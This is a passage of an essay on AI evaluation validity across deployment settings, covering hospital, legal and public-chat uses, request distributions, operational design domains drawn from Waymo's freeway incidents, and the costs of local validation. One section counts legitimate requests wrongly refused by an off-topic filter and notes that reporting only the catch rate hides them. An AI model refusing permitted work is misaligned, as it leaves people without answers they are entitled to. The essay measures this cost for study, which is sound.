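The interface can also change whether a model helps or harms. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better during practice, but worse than the control group once they lost access to it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely removed the harm. A developer who tested only one interface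 would have learned little about the effects of the other.

A period or model version is easy to name, and its cases often share causes of failure, as with the server faults at Anthropic. But by the time testers have a result, the period is over and the version may have been replaced. It makes more sense to treat a result as expiring when the version changes than to treat the version as a site.

Since no candidate has all four properties, a practical site is a combination, such as one organisation using one scaffold for one task in one language. With 200 organisations, ten tasks, five languages and three scaffolds, there are 30,000 possible combinations, many of which nobody uses. Evaluators can test a sample of the combinations in use and apply generalizability theory to estimate how much each factor affects the results, but they still have to choose which factors to include.

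### One model in three places

Suppose the same version of a model drafts discharge summaries in a hospital's note system, finds case law for a law firm, and answers anyone who opens an anonymous public chat. The people testing it in each setting cannot control what it saw in its original training. For them, holding out data means keeping it from the people who write the model's instructions and adjust its scaffold, and preferring records too recent or private for the model to have seen.

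| | Hospital note system | Law firm research tool | Anonymous public chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to hold out | Whole wards, or a second hospital | A practice area, a court, and recent cases | The latest weeks of traffic, and some languages or topics |
| Who can test it | The hospital and its software supplier | The firm and the tool's supplier | The developer, or outsiders it lets in |
| What the result covers | Similar records, with the same software and model version | Questions in the tested areas of law, up to the test date | The average over recent users |
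| What it leaves out | Care that later relies on the summary | Whether the law fits a client's circumstances | Groups the developer can't identify, and what users do next |

The hospital should hold out whole wards. Notes from one ward may share templates and abbreviations, so a random split would make the test too easy. The hospital also has to decide what counts as an error. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy", which reads well but presents a tentative observation as an established condition.

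They also cite C. Y. K. Williams and colleagues (not the Williams behind deployment simulation), who checked GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits. They found invented material in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. A hospital that repeated this check with 100 of its own records would know its rates only to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious problem but not to compare two good models.

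For the law firm, the court and the date matter as much as the topic. Mukundan and colleagues report that Dahl and colleagues found language models' legal errors varied across courts, cases and time. A firm that tests only questions about federal appeals should therefore not assume the result covers local courts. Even a correct statement of the law doesn't establish that a client qualifies for a benefit, because the research tool may never have prompted for the relevant facts. A lawyer can ask the client for them, so the tool is safer when the firm uses it than it would be if the client used it alone.

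Public chat has no such lawyer and no fixed list of users. Outsiders can write test questions but can't sample users' actual conversations. Draelos and colleagues, also cited by Mukundan and colleagues, had doctors assess 888 chatbot answers to 222 medical questions. The doctors judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The study shows that the chatbots could give harmful advice, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

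The three places also overlap. A doctor who is short of time may paste a patient's notes into the public chat and ask for a summary. The task is the same as in the hospital's note system, but in the public chat the model has no access to the full record, so the hospital's test does not apply.

### A probability for every possible request

A developer might try to avoid choosing sites altogether by treating all possible requests as one population. The overall failure rate would then be

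failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that a user sends request x, f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it, and the sum covers every possible request. Such a p is easy to define, but Mukundan and colleagues object that defining it gives no reason to believe that real requests will follow it.

They argue that what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the workflow around it, and that a record of past conversations alone isn't enough to determine how these interact. A claim about future performance therefore needs an assumption connecting the test data to future use, and a reason to accept that assumption. If nobody can justify it, they conclude, a benchmark average can't guarantee performance in the intended use.

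A model can alter its own p. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of everyday requests and 2% of medical ones, and 5% of requests are medical. The overall failure rate is (0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 2%), or about 0.2%. If its medical answers impress people enough to raise the medical share to 20%, the overall rate becomes 0.48%. Failures are then about two and a half times as common, even though the model has got no worse at either kind of request.

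Mukundan and colleagues make an exception for bounded workflows, where a distribution may be defensible. The hospital's note system is a plausible example because it summarises one kind of record in one place, and the hospital can count the notes it produces each month. For other uses, they recommend testing specific scenarios and making narrower claims, with explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions covered.

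Those who sample real traffic can reasonably reply that they don't need a probability for every possible request, because last month's conversations are a finite population. A random sample supports a claim about that month without any theory of how users behave, just as a random sample of forest squares supports a claim about a map. Extending the claim to next month only requires assuming that the traffic will be similar enough, which developers can check. OpenAI did so by comparing forecasts from deployment simulation with real traffic, and the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. This is evidence for the connection that Mukundan and colleagues ask for, though not a guarantee of it.

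Each model release gives roughly one observation of whether the mix of requests stays stable. The ChatGPT study made forecasts for three models, so its sample for this question is about three, however many conversations it uses. Forecasting from earlier conversations is impossible for a product with no earlier users, and weak for a model with new abilities.

### Operational design domains

Engineers of driverless cars face a similar problem, since nobody can list every situation on the road. They limit self-driving to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and type of road.

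In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins explains that a developer who has defined the domain must also show that the car drives safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state by stopping safely or handing control to a human driver. If the developer can't show enough safety within the stated conditions, it may need to restrict them further.

That happened to Waymo in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market but continued its city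 service, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

This partial response was possible because the domain was bounded. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV's order covers only California and that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo therefore has a specific ability to demonstrate, and it can collect evidence without carrying passengers on driverless freeway trips.

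Waymo's overall safety record would not have revealed the problem. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not affect that figure. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by a different system from today's.

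In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue from the case of driverless cars that the domain is part of any safety claim rather than a qualification added afterwards. They also want evaluators to report how much opportunity for failure there was, because a car that drives more miles has more chances to crash. A count of complaints about a chatbot is similarly hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how many conversations took place, and of what kind.

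A boundary doesn't make everything inside it safe. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had deployed a fix. The problem with closed freeway lanes also returned. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents, made changes and begun restoring the service in late July, but on 20 November it said it was still working on a remedy.

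How a company enforces a boundary matters too. Each car had to recognise a closure to stay out of closed lanes, and some failed. Waymo can keep driverless cars off freeways just by no longer sending them there. This wider restriction gives up many safe trips, but it doesn't rely on the cars' ability to recognise closures.

### Stated purposes for general-purpose models

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) describes the domain of a fully automated, level 5 car as unlimited, because the car could drive anywhere. Developers release general-purpose models with a similarly open-ended domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that this makes the models' risks intractable to assess, and proposes giving them operational design domains instead. The domain would cover the application, the people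 involved, how they interact with the system and the assets at risk. A model with many intended uses would need a separate risk assessment for each.

Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard approval for a generic vehicle. The comparison supports testing products rather than models. A regulator could approve the hospital's note system without deciding whether the model inside it is safe for every other purpose. The comparison is less helpful for public chat, whose main attraction is that people can ask it anything.

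A developer's usage policy can state a domain for the model without confining the model to it. The policy might forbid using the model to diagnose patients, but that rule is addressed to users and may have no effect on the model, so a worried person can still type in their symptoms and get an answer. To meet Hawkins's three requirements, the model would have to work well on permitted requests, recognise a request outside its scope, and respond to it safely, such as by refusing or referring the person to a doctor.

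Models have been poor at recognising which requests fall outside their purpose. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models a stated purpose and tested whether they accepted suitable requests and refused others. None did so reliably, although short additions to the prompt made refusals much better. Those models are more than a year old, so the result doesn't show how well current models do, but it is a reason to test them for this ability.

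*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends explicitly testing such requests. In its example, an assistant on a clinical research platform is meant to answer questions about settings and documentation, but users may ask it which treatment to choose, and even a correct answer could break the rules that govern the product.

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 300 fall outside its scope. If a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly refuses 2% of the others, 30 unsuitable requests get through and 194 legitimate ones go unanswered. A developer who reports only the 90% leaves out the wrongful refusals, which are most of the filter's errors.

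Limiting an agent's tools is more dependable, for the same reason that keeping cars off freeways is. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad access to files, commands and the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope and only the tools they need for it. An agent with no access to the prescribing system can't issue a prescription, whatever a user asks. Limiting tools does less to restrict what the agent says, so it can still give bad advice about medicines.

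Some boundaries depend on permission rather than ability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could move safely through a crowded hospital corridor but may not do so at certain hours. In its scheme, acting outside the approved domain voids the guarantees that depend on that domain. A developer could likewise apply a model's test results only to approved uses and describe other uses as untested, much as Meyer and Pebesma would leave parts of a map grey.

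### Four practical answers and who pays for them

Evaluators can narrow their claims, sample existing traffic, leave validation to deployers, or describe tasks by what they require of a model. They can combine these approaches, since each leaves a different gap.

| Approach | What it leaves uncovered | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim to tested contexts | Every other use | People with untested uses |
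| Sample existing traffic | New uses, other companies' products, and later consequences | The developer, and users who give up some privacy |
| Make deployers validate locally | People with no deployer, and rare failures | Deployers |
| Describe tasks by their demands | Demands that nobody recorded | Researchers, and users who must describe their own tasks |

Narrowing the claim is the easiest option for the developer. If it has tested the model on English discharge summaries, it can limit its claim to those. Someone who needs summaries in Welsh must then do without the model or use it without evidence. Mukundan and colleagues also warn that a limitation recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on what people do, so the limit needs to appear in the product and in staff procedures.

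Sampling traffic puts most of the expense on the developer, which can best afford it, but the developer then also holds the best evidence about its own product. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with driverless cars. Waymo's mileage data made a much better safety comparison possible, but it also gave a company with a stake in the result a large part in producing it. They don't reject such evidence, but they want the company to explain its data, definitions and comparisons clearly enough for others to check, and they want independent researchers to repeat the analysis where they can.

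Local validation suits the hospital and the law firm, which have their own cases and staff who can judge the answers. Mukundan and colleagues propose that the provider supply evidence of the model's abilities and known limits, and that the deployer show that this evidence applies locally. The deployer would also say in advance who can suspend use and which changes require a new test, such as a different model, patient population or workflow.

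A hospital that grades 400 summaries at ten minutes each spends about 67 hours to measure an accuracy of 85% to within 3.5 points. If 200 hospitals each do this for four model versions a year, the total is about 53,000 hours. Sharing evidence could remove some of the duplication, but Mukundan and colleagues don't think it can replace local evaluation. For anonymous users of a public chat, only the developer can do this work.

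Describing tasks by their demands might reduce local testing. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it summarises a document and 60% of the time when a question depends on current law.

| Law firm | Summaries | Questions on current law | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 66% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The model does equally well at firms A and B on each kind of task, so the 18-point gap between them comes from their different mixes of work. An evaluator who treated firms as sites would find that gap and might wrongly conclude that the model transfers badly. Firm C can forecast its own result from its mix of work. Averages can also hide differences between tasks within a single benchmark. Patel and colleagues describe a test over 40 industrial scenarios in which extended reasoning raised an agent's clarity score from 61% to 92% but left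 its data retrieval unchanged. A user who mainly needs data retrieved would gain nothing from the better average.

The forecast works only if the description includes everything that affects performance. To help check this, Patel and colleagues propose rewording a task, renaming the equipment ("Chiller 6" becomes "Unit-CHX-06"), shifting the dates, or adding irrelevant details. If the demands are the same but the score falls, the description has missed something. They have not yet run the full study.

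Local peculiarities are the hardest demands to anticipate, because an outsider may not know they exist. Nobody designing a list of demands for chest X-rays would have thought of the metal token in the corner. If firm C expected 75% but got 62%, the 13-point gap might come from badly scanned contracts or an unusual filing system. The firm would need about 90 graded cases to reliably detect a gap that large, and only people with access to its files could find the cause.
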